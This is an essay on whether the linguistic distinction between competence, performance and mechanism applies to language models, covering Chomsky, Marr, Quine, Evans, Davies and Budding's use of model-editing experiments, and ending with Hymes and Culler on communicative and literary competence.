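# Competence and mechanism: what it means to say that a language model knows a language

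## What competence, performance and mechanism mean

In linguistics, competence is a person's knowledge of a language, and performance is the use of that knowledge in speaking, listening, reading or writing. A mechanism is the set of parts and steps, in a brain or a computer, that turns an input into an output. Linguists distinguished competence from performance with human speakers in mind, and literary theorists later extended the term "competence" to cover the conventions that a reader has to know. Researchers now ask whether the distinction also applies to language models, the neural networks behind systems such as ChatGPT, which learn a language from examples of text, with no grammar written in beforehand.

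English speakers accept "The keys to the cabinet are on the table" and reject the same sentence with "is". The rule is that a verb agrees in number with the head of its subject, which is the main noun of the subject phrase, here the plural "keys". Knowing this rule is part of competence. Someone who knows it will still sometimes say "is", because the singular "cabinet" is next to the verb. Both the slip and the correct sentence are performance. The mechanism is whatever happens in the speaker's head to select the verb form.

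### Chomsky's distinction

The linguist Noam Chomsky gave "competence" and "performance" the meanings that later writers mostly start from in *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965). He took linguistic theory to be about an ideal speaker-listener who lives in a completely uniform speech community, knows its language perfectly, and applies that knowledge without error, unaffected by limited memory, distraction or lapses of attention. Only for this imaginary person would a record of speech directly reflect knowledge, because real talk is full of false starts, broken rules and changes of plan halfway through. Competence is only one of the factors behind an utterance, so linguists have to infer it from data that the other factors have distorted. Chomsky adds that a child learning the language has to do the same.

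The Swiss linguist Ferdinand de Saussure had drawn a similar distinction before Chomsky, in his *Course in General Linguistics* (1916). He separated *langue*, the system of signs that makes up a language, from *parole*, the individual acts of speaking, and compared them to the rules of chess and the moves a player chooses. Chomsky acknowledged the similarity but thought *langue* was too much like an inventory of items. He wanted a system of rules that could cover an unlimited number of sentences.

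A grammar, on this view, is a description of the ideal speaker's competence. Chomsky calls a grammar generative when it is fully explicit, so that it assigns a structure to each sentence without relying on the intelligence of the person who consults it. A toy grammar for the sentence about the keys shows what that involves. Let *n* stand for either "singular" or "plural", the same value throughout a rule:

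- sentence → noun phrase(*n*) + verb phrase(*n*)
- noun phrase(*n*) → "the" + noun(*n*)
- noun phrase(*n*) → noun phrase(*n*) + prepositional phrase
- prepositional phrase → preposition + noun phrase (of either number)
- verb phrase(*n*) → verb(*n*) + prepositional phrase

The number of "keys" passes up to the whole phrase "the keys to the cabinet" and from there to the verb. The number of "cabinet" doesn't reach the verb, because the third rule takes nothing from the prepositional phrase. So the grammar derives the sentence with "are" but not the one with "is". The third rule can also apply to its own result any number of times, giving phrases like "the keys to the cabinet in the kitchen of the house", and the verb stays plural however many singular nouns come between "keys" and the verb.

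Those arrows describe the structure of sentences, and Chomsky stresses that they are not steps a speaker follows. "Generate" is a term from logic, and a grammar generates a sentence in the sense of assigning it a structure, whether or not anybody ever utters it. A speaker who followed the rules in order would first decide to produce a sentence, then divide it into a subject and a predicate, and choose the words, and therefore the topic, last. Chomsky calls that absurd. Many procedures, some fast and some hopelessly slow, could find the structure of a sentence under the same grammar, and the grammar does not specify which one to use. It determines which strings are sentences, which sentences are ambiguous and which are paraphrases of each other, but it does not provide a sensible method for working any of this out. It also does not describe what speakers believe about their language, since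 most of them could not state the rules (philosophers speak of tacit knowledge) and may well be wrong about them when they try.

The gap between knowledge and use also explains why linguists distinguish acceptable sentences from grammatical ones. Chomsky calls an utterance acceptable if it is natural and immediately comprehensible. He treats acceptability as a matter of performance and grammaticality as a matter of competence. "The man who the boy who the students recognized pointed out" is a grammatical subject phrase, in which the students recognized the boy and the boy pointed out the man, but few people can follow it at normal speed because of the load on memory. Chomsky argues that no particular rule of grammar could exclude such phrases. A sentence can also be easy to understand but plainly ungrammatical, such as "the book who you read was a best seller". Chomsky regards both properties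 as matters of degree, on scales that do not coincide. He also doubted that anyone would find an operational test that completely separates grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones, and this doubt applies to every attempt to test competence, in people or in machines.

### How a language model works

A language model assigns probabilities to text. The software first splits the text into tokens, which are often whole words and sometimes parts of words. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, represents "linguistics" as three tokens: "ling", "u" and "istics" (an example from the philosopher Raphaël Millière's *Language Models as Models of Language*). Given any sequence of tokens, the network computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next.

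The network is a long chain of arithmetic. Some of its numbers, the weights or parameters, stay the same from one text to the next. Others, the activations, are the intermediate results that the network computes for each input as it turns tokens into probabilities. Before training, the weights are arbitrary and the predictions are no better than chance. The training program gives the network a stretch of real text, compares its prediction with the actual next token, and shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this over a vast amount of text. Nobody supplies a rule of agreement at any point, so if the trained network favours "are" after "The keys to the cabinet", that preference came from these small adjustments.

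Nearly all current models are Transformers, networks built around a mechanism called self-attention. An attention head computes a score for each preceding token and blends the information at those positions in proportion to their scores. When the next token is a verb, a head may give a high score to the verb's subject, even if it is far back, and a low score to the nouns in between. Millière counts 9,216 heads in GPT-3, 96 in each of 96 layers. Each head has its own weights, so different heads can specialise in different kinds of dependency between words.

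The probabilities of single tokens add up to something more useful, a probability for a whole text. If a text *x* consists of the tokens *x*₁, *x*₂, …, *x*ₜ and so on to the last, then

P(*x*) = ∏ P(*x*ₜ | *x*₁, …, *x*ₜ₋₁)

or, in words, the probability of the text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each one given all the tokens before it. This is the chain rule of probability theory and involves no assumption about language. It lets one network do two jobs. To score an existing text, a researcher runs it through the network, picks out the probability that each actual token received, and multiplies. To write a new text, a program picks a next token according to the probabilities, appends it, and runs the network again on the longer sequence.

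Scoring makes it possible to put the example to a model. Write *a* for "The keys to the cabinet" and *r* for "on the table". The tokens before the verb are the same in both versions, so their probabilities cancel when one divides the probability of the first sentence by that of the second:

P(*a* are *r*) / P(*a* is *r*) = [P(are | *a*) / P(is | *a*)] × [P(*r* | *a* are) / P(*r* | *a* is)]

In an invented example, the network gives "are" a probability of 0.30 and "is" 0.05, and "on the table" is equally likely after either. The grammatical sentence is six times as probable as the ungrammatical one. Researchers often work with surprisal, the negative logarithm of a probability, because logarithms turn the product of word probabilities into a sum. In base 2, the surprisal is about 1.7 bits for "are" and about 4.3 bits for "is".

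Generating text involves a further choice, made outside the network. The program may always take the most probable token, or it may draw one at random in proportion to the probabilities. With the invented figures, the first policy always produces "are" rather than "is". The second produces "is" about once for every six times it produces "are", although the weights and the preference they embody are the same in both cases.

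### Behaviour and the machinery behind it

Researchers can study a language model through the texts it writes, which anyone can collect, or through its weights, if they have access to them. Bill Benzon, an independent scholar of literature and cognition, proposed dividing the work this way in a January 2023 working paper on ChatGPT's "discursive competence". For Benzon, analysing the texts (his were mostly stories, definitions and readings of films) is a way to investigate the model's competence, while examining the weights is a way to investigate its "performance mechanisms".

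The terms "competence" and "performance" are Chomsky's, but their use has changed. In his sense, a transcript of ChatGPT records performance: what the system did on one occasion, with one prompt and one method of sampling tokens. A claim about competence is an inference from many such records, and it can be wrong even if every record is accurate. The mechanism is the weights and activations that produce the behaviour, good or bad. The same mechanism produces a correct "are" on one occasion and an incorrect "is" on another, and an account of it has to explain both, whereas a grammar covers only the first and classes the second as an error.

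Chomsky is partly responsible for the confusion between performance and mechanism. He said that a grammar does not describe how a speaker constructs a sentence, and he assigned that question to "the theory of performance". "Performance" therefore came to mean both what people do and the internal mechanisms by which they do it. This caused limited trouble in the study of humans, because for most of the time since 1965 linguists had plenty of behavior to study and very little access to the mechanisms. With a language model, they can study both extensively, and using one word for both hides the possibility that behavior and mechanisms support different conclusions.

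Different procedures can easily produce the same verb agreement. A speaker or a network might copy the number of the nearest noun, copy the number of the first noun in the sentence, or find the head of the subject and copy its number. All three procedures yield "are" in "The keys are on the table". After "The keys to the cabinet", the nearest-noun procedure yields "is" and the other two yield "are". Telling those two apart requires a sentence such as "In the drawers the key is hard to find", where the first noun is plural and the subject is singular. A system that correctly chooses "are" after "The keys to the cabinet" may therefore be using the first-noun procedure, which does not identify the subject at all. An occasional "is" there does not establish that a speaker lacks the rule either, because a procedure that looks for the head can still go wrong when another noun intervenes.

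Benzon's practical advice still applies when the labels change. He expected that a better description of what ChatGPT can do would give researchers clues about what to look for in its weights. That expectation has a respectable history in vision research.

### Marr's three levels

The neuroscientist David Marr (1982) argued that fully understanding an information-processing device requires understanding it at three levels, which he illustrated with a supermarket cash register. The top level, which he called the computational theory, concerns what the device does and why. A cash register adds rather than multiplies because of what shoppers and shops expect of a bill: buying nothing should cost nothing, the order of the goods should make no difference, splitting them into two piles and paying for each should come to the same total, and buying an item and returning it should leave the customer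 where he began. Together, those conditions define addition. The middle level is the choice of a representation and an algorithm, such as Arabic numerals and the school method of adding the rightmost digits first and carrying. Binary numbers and another method would also work. The bottom level is the hardware, which can differ even when the algorithm is the same. A child adding with a pencil, for example, may follow the same algorithm as the register's transistors.

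The levels constrain each other only loosely, so a given fact may need explaining at only one of them. For example, the afterimage that follows a long look at a light bulb is mainly a fact about the physical machinery of the eye. Errors tend to be informative about the middle level, because different algorithms fail in different ways when they are pushed to their limits or lack information. But Marr gave priority to the top level. He thought that trying to understand perception from neurons alone was like trying to understand bird flight from feathers alone, without aerodynamics.

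Marr placed Chomsky's grammar at the top level because it specifies the structure of an English sentence but not how anyone arrives at it. Its rules look like steps in a computation, which had confused people. The computer scientist Terry Winograd, for example, had objected that the theory could not be run in reverse and so could not work on a computer. Marr thought that formulating the theory and finding a workable algorithm were separate tasks, and that both were necessary. In the example of the keys, the top level is the relation between a subject phrase and the form of its verb. The middle level is the procedure that selects "are", which might be any of those described above, and the bottom level is neurons or computer chips. "Mechanism" here covers the two lower levels, though with language models most of the interest lies in the middle one, since the same weights can run on different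 chips.

Performance has no comparable place in Marr's scheme. Marr said only that his division between what and how was "roughly" Chomsky's, and noted that performance, in Chomsky's sense, also included other things, such as stopping in the middle of an utterance. Breaking off because the doorbell rang is an event with causes at several levels, and some outside the speaker, rather than an algorithm or a piece of hardware.

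Some philosophers of cognitive science think that competence does not belong in the scheme either. Franks (1995) argued in *On Explanation in the Cognitive Sciences* that explanation down through three levels often fails, particularly when it starts from a theory of competence. His reason, restated in *Idealizations, competence and explanation*, a reply to his critic Patterson, is that competence explanations are idealised by their nature. A working cash register really does add, so an engineer can ask which algorithm it uses. But a real speaker does not produce and accept exactly the sentences that the grammar allows. An accurate account of the procedure in the speaker's head would therefore describe a different function, one that includes the slips and memory limits, and no procedure in the head would carry out the grammar exactly. Patterson had denied that idealisation was involved, and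 held that competence and performance are separate systems, to which a single explanation in levels does not apply. On either view, it is a mistake to expect a single explanation to lead from a grammar down through the levels to behaviour.

The usual placement is still a reasonable convention if we remember the idealisation, but it leaves two questions about language models. The first is whether researchers can test a competence account, such as a grammar or a set of conventions for reading, on a trained model when they can observe only its behaviour and machinery. The second is whether the distinction between competence and performance applies to such a model at all. A speaker who says "The keys to the cabinet is on the table" has broken a rule she knows. But a network trained to predict text has learned from other people's performance, including their slips. If it produces the same "is",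 it is not obvious what would make this an error in applying its knowledge rather than part of what it learned.

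## What it takes to know a rule without being able to state it

The toy grammar for "The keys to the cabinet are on the table" has one rule that joins a noun phrase of number *n* to a verb phrase of the same number. A linguist could write that rule out twice, once for the singular and once for the plural, and do the same with the other rules that mention *n*. The longer grammar would allow exactly the same sentences, which makes the two grammars extensionally equivalent. If a grammar only had to list the sentences of English correctly, choosing between them would be a matter of convenience. But a linguist who calls a grammar an account of a speaker's competence usually claims that the speaker has this grammar and not its equivalents, even though she can state none of them. Philosophers have argued for more than fifty years about what would make such a claim true.

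### Quine's challenge

In *Methodological Reflections on Current Linguistic Theory*, the philosopher W. V. Quine (1970) doubted that anyone had given a clear sense to the claim that people can know a rule without being able to state it. He distinguished behaviour that fits a rule from behaviour guided by one. Behaviour fits a rule if the rule describes it correctly, so a falling stone fits the law of falling bodies. A rule guides behaviour only if it helps cause that behaviour, and Quine also required that the person know the rule and be able to state it.

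His illustration was a pair of Danish schools. The boys at one learn English from an old-fashioned grammar that leans on Latin, and the boys at the other learn it from the simpler grammar of the Danish linguist Otto Jespersen. Suppose that the two grammars are extensionally equivalent (Quine conceded that the real ones are not quite). In the end all the boys sound alike. Both grammars fit everything they say, but each guides only half of them. Both also fit the speech of people who grew up with English, and neither guides it. The argument then goes roughly like this:

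1. Behaviour can fit a rule that does not guide it.
2. More than one manageable grammar fits the sentences of English.
3. Native speakers cannot state these grammars, so none of the grammars guides them in the ordinary sense.
4. Speakers' judgements about which strings of words are sentences cannot favour one of the grammars, because equivalent grammars agree about every string.
5. So anyone who holds that one grammar is the speakers' own needs evidence of another kind, and has to say what would count as such evidence.

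Quine's rival grammars agree on every possible sentence, whereas the rules in Saul Kripke's later puzzle agree only on the cases met so far. One might expect the rivals of a good grammar to be hopelessly complicated, in which case every speaker would presumably have the simple one. Quine answered that linguists could then keep choosing the simplest grammar, as they always had, and that talk of what speakers have in mind would add nothing.

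Asking the speakers does not help either. Suppose one grammar divides the string ABC into AB and C, while an equivalent grammar divides it into A and BC. A linguist can ask native speakers which parts are the real ones, but Quine thought this circular, because nobody has yet explained what "real" means in the question. He thought an answer might come from speakers' dispositions to accept some transformations of a sentence, or some inferences, but not others, and he allowed that with clear criteria he could come to believe in unstated rules.

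Chomsky saw little value in dispositions of this kind. He had called the probability of a sentence a useless notion because, he argued, the probability of his uttering a given English sentence was indistinguishable from the probability of his uttering a given Japanese one. Quine replied that dispositions are always relative to circumstances, and that solubility would also be a useless property if chemists defined it without mentioning water. A language model's next-token probabilities are dispositions in Quine's sense, since each is conditional on the preceding text.

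Chomsky replied to the main challenge that linguistics faces only the ordinary underdetermination of theory by evidence. In physics, too, several theories can fit all the observations to date. Physicists then look for further observations and prefer the theory that explains more, rather than concluding that none of them is true. Linguists can do the same, and their evidence is not limited to judgements about strings. The way children learn a language, or the structure of other languages, may favour one grammar over its equivalent. In *Quine and Chomsky*, written forty years after Quine's paper, King reports a general consensus that Chomsky had answered Quine, but argues that the consensus is wrong.

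Chomsky's reply defeats the idea that equivalent grammars must be equally true of a speaker, but it does not provide the criteria that Quine wanted. Physicists who compare two theories can usually say what the world would be like if one were true and the other false. For two equivalent grammars, someone still has to say how the speaker would differ depending on which grammar was true of them.

### Evans's hundred sentences

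The British philosopher Gareth Evans did so in 1981, for a language small enough to write out in full. It has ten names (*a*, *b*, *c* and so on), ten predicates (*F*, *G*, *H* and so on), and one way of making a sentence, which is to couple a predicate with a name. That gives 10 × 10 = 100 sentences, which fill a grid. One corner of it looks like this:

| | *F* | *G* |
|---|---|---|
| ***a*** | *Fa*: John is bald | *Ga*: John is happy |
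| ***b*** | *Fb*: Harry is bald | *Gb*: Harry is happy |

One theory of what the sentences mean simply lists the contents of the grid. It has a hundred separate axioms, such as "*Fa* is true if and only if John is bald". A second theory has one axiom for each of the twenty words and one more for combining them, 21 in all. It yields the same result for *Fa* by a short derivation:

- *a* denotes John.
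- An object satisfies *F* if and only if it is bald.
- A sentence that couples a name with a predicate is true if and only if the object that the name denotes satisfies the predicate.
- Therefore *Fa* is true if and only if John is bald.

The two theories agree about all hundred sentences, and a speaker who understands the language fits both. Evans proposed that they differ over the internal states that produce her understanding. She has a hundred such states if the list is right, and twenty, one for each word, if the word-by-word theory is right. Two of those twenty states help to explain her reaction to each sentence, and each state helps to explain her reactions to ten sentences.

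Wright (1986), in *How Can the Theory of Meaning be a Philosophical Project?*, sets out Evans's definition of tacit knowledge. A speaker tacitly knows that *a* denotes John if and only if she has this disposition: for every predicate Φ and every property ψ, if she tacitly knows that an object satisfies Φ just when it is ψ, and she hears the sentence Φ*a*, then she will judge that the sentence is true if and only if John is ψ. The definition for predicates is the same, with the roles of name and predicate swapped. Evans used "disposition" to mean an underlying state that causes the judgements, so the definition does more than summarise them.

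Learning and forgetting provide evidence about which states a speaker has. If the language gains an eleventh name, *k*, for Kate, a speaker with one state per word who gathers from *Fk* that *k* names Kate can immediately understand *Gk*, *Hk* and the other new sentences. A speaker with one state per sentence who learns *Fk* must still learn the other nine. If an injury destroys the state for *a*, the speaker with word states loses the ten sentences that contain *a* and keeps the other ninety. If it also destroys the state for *F*, she loses nineteen in total, because *Fa* contains both. If a speaker with sentence states loses ten sentences to an injury, there is no reason to expect them to have a word in common.

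This is the sort of evidence Quine asked for, because it concerns observable behaviour and goes beyond which strings a speaker accepts. It also distinguishes the two agreement grammars. A speaker with separate rules for singular and plural could lose one and keep the other, for example choosing correct verbs after singular subjects but guessing after plural ones, whereas a speaker with the single rule would lose both abilities together.

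Wright agreed that such data would be highly significant, but he doubted that they supported the word-by-word theory as a theory of meaning. A theorist could keep the list of a hundred axioms and add a causal hypothesis, such as that a single brain state is involved in understanding every sentence containing *a*. Together they explain the learning and the loss equally well, and neither contains an axiom about what *a* denotes. Wright also noticed that none of Evans's twenty states corresponds to the twenty-first axiom, which covers combination. Under Evans's definitions of the states for *F* and *a*, anyone who has both already understands *Fa*, but nothing can be derived from the theory without that axiom.

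*Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?* (2020), a post on a philosophy blog, describes the philosopher Miller's reply to a related complaint of Wright's. Miller argues that if a theory has to deliver the right meanings for sentences, it is a theory of meaning, whatever its axioms state. Researchers who test a language model don't need to settle that dispute. They can check the causal hypothesis, which both sides agree has content.

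### Davies's common cause and Peacocke's level 1.5

Martin Davies, who developed Evans's account, saw that the pattern in which a speaker loses sentences can be misleading evidence of how she stores them. He imagined a speaker whose memory is a ten-by-ten grid with the meaning of one whole sentence in each cell. The cells depend on two kinds of nutrient, and when the supply fails, the speaker loses a whole row or column, which contains every sentence with a certain name or a certain predicate. She forgets just as Evans would expect of someone with word states, even though her memory is a list of whole sentences and their meanings.

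Davies's explanation was that the flow of nutrients is not sensitive to the information in the cells. He therefore turned to how speakers revise what they know. Suppose that *a* turns out to name James, not John. A speaker with word states makes one correction, which changes her understanding of ten sentences, while the speaker with the grid has to correct ten entries, regardless of how the nutrients flow.

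Revision can also distinguish the theory with 21 axioms from a version with 20, which builds the rule for combining names and predicates into the predicate axioms. In that version, the axiom for *F* says that a sentence made of *F* and a name is true if and only if the thing named is bald. Suppose people began to use such sentences to deny that the predicate applies to the thing named. A speaker with a separate axiom for combination would have to revise only that axiom, while a speaker with the shorter theory would have to revise all ten predicate axioms. The subtitle of Davies's 1987 paper, "can a 5% difference matter?", refers to this difference of one axiom in twenty.

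The blog post raises the doubt that somebody could also invent an explanation of revision in terms of nutrients. Davies tied the theory more closely to the causes of behaviour, but he did not explain what makes a causal process informational. That seems right, though the same objection applies to nearly every theory in cognitive science.

In 1990 Davies gave his idea a form that applies to any machine, and Céline Budding took it up for language models in *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (2025). Consider several transitions from an input to an output that share a pattern, such as hearing a sentence containing *a* and forming a belief about John. Davies calls the process causally systematic relative to that pattern if a single component of the system, the causal common factor, operates in all of those transitions and explains why they follow the pattern. On this account, a system has tacit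 knowledge of a rule when the rule corresponds to such a factor.

The philosopher Christopher Peacocke found a place for claims like this in Marr's scheme. His "level 1.5" lies between the top level (what a system computes) and the middle one (the procedure), and a description at this level states what information the procedure draws on. Evans's two theories are indistinguishable at the top level, since both pair the same sentences with the same meanings. They differ at level 1.5, because a speaker who knows one theory draws on information about words, while a speaker who knows the other draws on information about whole sentences. Two speakers who both draw on information about words can still follow different procedures if one looks up the name first and the other starts with the predicate. Level 1.5 is a reasonable candidate for the midpoint between fitting and guiding that Quine found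 obscure.

Wright's own proposal was similar, and he explained it with homing pigeons. To understand how a pigeon gets home from an unfamiliar place, a scientist could write a program that turns what the bird can sense into a direction to fly, and then investigate how the bird's nervous system embodies the program. The scientist need not credit the pigeon with beliefs about navigation. Wright saw no reason why the items of information in the program should match brain states one to one, and he admitted that philosophers still had to explain what it is for a system to embody information. Both points also apply to neural networks, where a single rule may be spread over thousands of weights.

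### Can a language model meet Davies's conditions?

Budding argues that it can. She presents tacit knowledge as a middle case between explicit knowledge, as in a program that looks up a rule in a database, and mere conformity, in which behaviour fits the rule and nothing follows about causes. Her example is a small network that completes sentences about tourist attractions with "Paris" or "Berlin". For it to have tacit knowledge of where the attractions are, it must meet three conditions that she takes from Davies:

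- Semantic description: the inputs and outputs must stand for something. "To see the Eiffel Tower, I need to go to" is about the Eiffel Tower, and "Paris" is the name of a city.
- Causal systematicity: one common factor must produce the answer for all the inputs about the Eiffel Tower, however they are worded, and another must do so for the Brandenburg Gate. A network that had memorised every prompt separately would fail here even if all its answers were right.
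- Syntactic structure: all inputs with the relevant meaning must share some property that sends them to the common factor. "Syntactic" has nothing to do with grammar in this context. Davies used it for the physical properties of an input that determine what the system does with it.

Davies denied that neural networks of the usual kind could have tacit knowledge, because he thought they failed the condition on syntactic structure. In a conventional computer program, the symbol for "coffee" is the same wherever it occurs. A network represents "coffee" as a pattern of activity over many units, and the pattern in "drinking coffee" differs slightly from the one in "a cup of coffee". Davies reasoned that because the inputs about coffee have no single property in common, nothing ensures that the same component handles them all, so causal systematicity fails too.

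In reply, Budding weakens the condition so that inputs no longer need to share an identical property. A Transformer begins with an embedding layer, which turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. Words that occur in similar contexts have similar vectors, so inputs with similar meanings end up close together in the vector space. Budding argues that this closeness is enough to send them along the same path through the network.

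Davies's coffee example is weaker against Transformers than this reply suggests. The embedding layer gives every occurrence of a token the same vector, apart from information about its position, so "coffee" does have a constant property at the input. Context comes in only when the attention heads blend the vectors in later layers. The problem remains for different wordings of one thought, which may have few tokens in common. Requiring only that their vectors be close seems too weak, because Paris and Berlin turn up in similar contexts and so will also have fairly close vectors, yet the network has to distinguish them. This weaker condition therefore doesn't establish much without causal systematicity, which Budding needs an experiment to show.

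### Editing a fact

She uses a 2022 experiment in which Meng and colleagues tried to find and change individual facts inside early models such as GPT-J. Each layer of a Transformer contains attention heads and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes the activations at each position separately. Meng and colleagues wanted to know which of these components mattered for a given fact.

Meng and colleagues first used causal tracing. In Budding's example, the model receives "The Eiffel Tower is located in" and predicts "Paris". The researchers corrupt the activations so that the model no longer gives this answer, then restore the original activations step by step until it does. The important activations are those that bring the answer back, and in this study they were largely in MLPs in the middle layers. This led Meng and colleagues to treat an MLP as a store of keys and values. The key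 is the subject's activation pattern at its last token (here "Tower"), and the value is a pattern that represents properties of the subject, including its location.

They then changed the fact, with a method they called rank-one model editing, or ROME. In a simplified version, part of the MLP is a matrix *W* that turns the key *k* into the value *v*, so *Wk* = *v*. The researcher computes a new value *u* that would make the model answer "Rome", and replaces *W* with

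*W*′ = *W* + (*u* − *v*)*k*ᵀ / (*k*ᵀ*k*)

The new matrix gives *W*′*k* = *v* + (*u* − *v*) = *u* for the old key, as intended. The output for any other key *j* changes by (*u* − *v*) times *k*ᵀ*j* / *k*ᵀ*k*. This factor is near 1 if *j* is almost the same as *k*, and 0 if the two are perpendicular. (The actual method uses a more careful formula that protects other keys.) An edit should therefore carry over to sentences that produce nearly the same key and leave the others alone.

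Meng and colleagues measured generalisation, which is how often the new answer also appeared with paraphrases of the prompt, and specificity, which is how often unrelated answers stayed the same. Budding reports that both were high, though short of 100 per cent. In her example, a model edited to place the tower in Berlin mentions passing the Brandenburg Gate on the way there. If the network had stored each wording separately, an edit made with one wording would have left the others unchanged. She concludes that the MLP works as a kind of causal common factor, and calls the evidence compelling but preliminary.

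The result counts against pure memorisation of sentences, but it doesn't decide between Evans's two theories. "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris" and its paraphrases all express one fact, which corresponds to a single cell of his grid. A system with a separate state for each of the hundred cells would pass a paraphrase test perfectly, as long as each state handled every wording of its fact. To show that a model draws on information about words or rules, an intervention has to change a whole row or column at once. For agreement, this means altering whatever represents "plural" and checking that the verb changes after any subject.

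Edits also generalise most easily to paraphrases. A person who came to believe that the tower is in Rome would also believe that it is in Italy and that a visitor from Paris needs a train or a plane to see it. A paraphrase score does not measure whether the model makes these further changes. The sentence about the Brandenburg Gate is one success of that sort. Budding herself warns that edits can fail to generalise and can disturb unrelated predictions, perhaps because the same units take part in many computations.

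Another criticism is that a successful edit is weak evidence that the fact was stored where the researcher made the change. Budding reports that when Hase and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment, edits in other places worked about as well as edits in the place that causal tracing had picked out. An edit might install a new association that overrides the old one from somewhere else along the path. As in Davies's nutrient problem, the intervention has the effects one would expect if the information were in that component, but the information may be elsewhere. Budding accepts that causal tracing may not reliably find the common factors, and suggests that a fact may be spread over several layers that partly duplicate each other.

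She also thinks it reasonable to assume that models newer than GPT-J have tacit knowledge, since they perform better. Better performance alone can't support that, because a system that merely conformed to more rules would also perform better. Testing the assumption requires running the same interventions on the newer models.

### Is it knowledge?

Even if an experiment found a common factor behind a model's verb agreement, or a speaker's, it would still be open whether to call it "knowledge". Evans thought that tacit knowledge was a different kind of state from ordinary belief, and Wright retells his argument with a rat that avoids a poisonous food. We might casually say that the rat believes the food is poisonous, but this "belief" only ever leads it to avoid the food. A person with the same belief can keep the food from her family, give it to them, or take a little every day to build up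 resistance, depending on what else she believes and wants. By this standard, a speaker's grasp of an axiom about *a* is like the rat's state, since it serves only to interpret sentences that contain *a*. Evans added that this grasp does not combine with the speaker's other beliefs to produce new ones, and that she needn't have the concepts a theorist would use to state the axiom.

The blog post concludes, more harshly, that this is not knowledge at all, because it has no connection with the speaker's reasons. Other philosophers defend calling it knowledge. Knowles (2000), in *Knowledge of grammar as a propositional attitude*, uses "cognitivism" for Chomsky's view that people know the principles of their grammar in much the same sense as they know ordinary facts. He argues that linguists still separate competence from performance as clearly as ever, despite their interest in the modules that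 process language, and that a multi-level account like Marr's account of vision does not suit competence. He also defends cognitivism against objections like Evans's, that grammatical knowledge is isolated and that speakers lack the relevant concepts.

Collins (2007), in *Linguistic competence without knowledge of language*, accepts Chomsky's distinction between competence and performance but doesn't treat competence as knowledge. On his reading, many systems work together when someone speaks or listens, and "competence" refers to one of them, studied separately. The distinction therefore doesn't require speakers to know a set of rules or to have any other particular relation to them.

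Collins's reading is easier to apply to a language model, because the question becomes whether some part of the network handles grammar and can be studied separately from whatever handles facts, topic and style. Cognitivism would require much more. Surprisingly, a model's facts may meet Evans's test better than its grammar does, since a chatbot can use the location of the Eiffel Tower to plan a trip, write a story or mislead someone. Budding reasonably sets aside the question of stronger kinds of knowledge, since her three conditions don't depend on it.

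A chatbot can also recite the rule of agreement, which many native speakers cannot do. This meets only part of Quine's definition of guidance, which also requires the rule to be a cause of the behaviour. The network may have learned to state the rule from grammar books and to choose "are" after "The keys to the cabinet" from millions of other sentences, with the two abilities relying on mostly different weights. Measuring how much they overlap would require intervening on the weights or activations.

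## What a reader and a writer have to share

Gareth Evans's account of tacit knowledge concerns the states inside one head, so his speaker could have been the only person alive who knew her hundred sentences. Communication takes at least two people, and a shared grammar doesn't seem to be enough for it. Someone who finds a note with the words "The keys to the cabinet are on the table" needs to know which cabinet and which table the writer meant. If she finds the same words in a book of poems, she needs to know that nobody is telling her where to find keys. Since the 1960s, theorists have given several accounts of this further knowledge, which differ over what people share and with whom.

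### When to speak, and how

The American linguist and anthropologist Dell Hymes introduced the term "communicative competence" in 1966, in reaction to the distinction Chomsky had drawn the year before. Children learn which sentences are grammatical, but they also learn when to talk, when to keep quiet, and what to talk about with whom and how. Hymes later wrote that a child who was equally likely to say any grammatical sentence at any moment would be a social monster.

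In *On Communicative Competence* (1972), Dell Hymes asked four questions about an utterance: whether the language permits it, whether people can manage it with their memory and other resources, whether it suits the situation, and whether anyone actually says such things. Chomsky's phrase "the man who the boy who the students recognized pointed out" is grammatical but too hard for people to process. "The keys to the cabinet are on the table" is grammatical and easy to process, but it would be badly unsuited as a reply to news of a death.

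The members of a speech community share this knowledge, which differs between communities. Hymes drew his evidence from ethnographers, who had lived among speakers and observed them. He cited a report that the Araucanians of Chile find it insulting to be asked a question twice. No grammar of their language would include that fact, so a visitor who had learned only the grammar could offend people by repeating a question.

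Hymes's concept of competence differs in kind from Chomsky's and is broader, because it includes the ability to use knowledge. Hymes counted motivation as part of that ability, so a person who knows the rules of polite conversation but is too shy to follow them is less competent in his sense. This definition suits language teachers but is less helpful to anyone who wants to separate what people know from how they use it.

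### Reading a sentence as a poem

Jonathan Culler stayed closer to Chomsky. In *Structuralist Poetics* (1975) he imagined someone who knows a language well but has never met any literature. Given a poem, this person would understand the phrases and sentences but have no idea what to make of them. He lacks what Culler called literary competence, a mastery of the conventions by which readers turn sentences into literary structures and meanings. Readers and writers share these conventions, and writers rely on them even when they set out to break them.

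One of Culler's examples, which he took from the French critic Gérard Genette, is a newspaper report of a fatal car crash, divided into lines as if it were verse. The words stay the same, but a reader treats them differently. The sentence about the keys will do as well:

> The keys  
> to the cabinet  
> are on the table.

When this sentence is on a note, the reader uses it only to find the keys. A reader who takes it as a poem expects more. Under Culler's "rule of significance", she reads the poem as expressing an attitude to some important human problem, so it must be about more than where the keys are. She may start to think about things that people lock away. She also expects the parts to form a whole, and the line breaks are now among the parts. The first line ends before she learns where the keys are, and the closed cabinet comes between them and the table where they lie. Culler expects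 metaphor to be coherent, both among the objects and among the things they represent. If the keys represent a way to learn a secret, the cabinet should be whatever hides it, and the table a place where everyone can see. The poem is then about a secret that anybody could have discovered but nobody did.

Another reader might decide that someone has left home for good and put the keys down on the way out. The two readings conflict, but the same expectations lead to both. This mattered to Culler, who wanted to explain why a poem can have several meanings but not just any meaning.

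His evidence was mainly judgements like these about which interpretations seem plausible, which he used as Chomsky used speakers' judgements about sentences. He also pointed out that schools and universities spend years teaching people to read literature, which would be odd if knowing the language were enough. He wanted to describe what an ideal reader would have to know to produce readings that others accept, so he did not survey readers. His position is weaker than the linguist's because almost every English speaker rejects "The keys is on the table", while people differ a good deal over which readings of a poem are acceptable.

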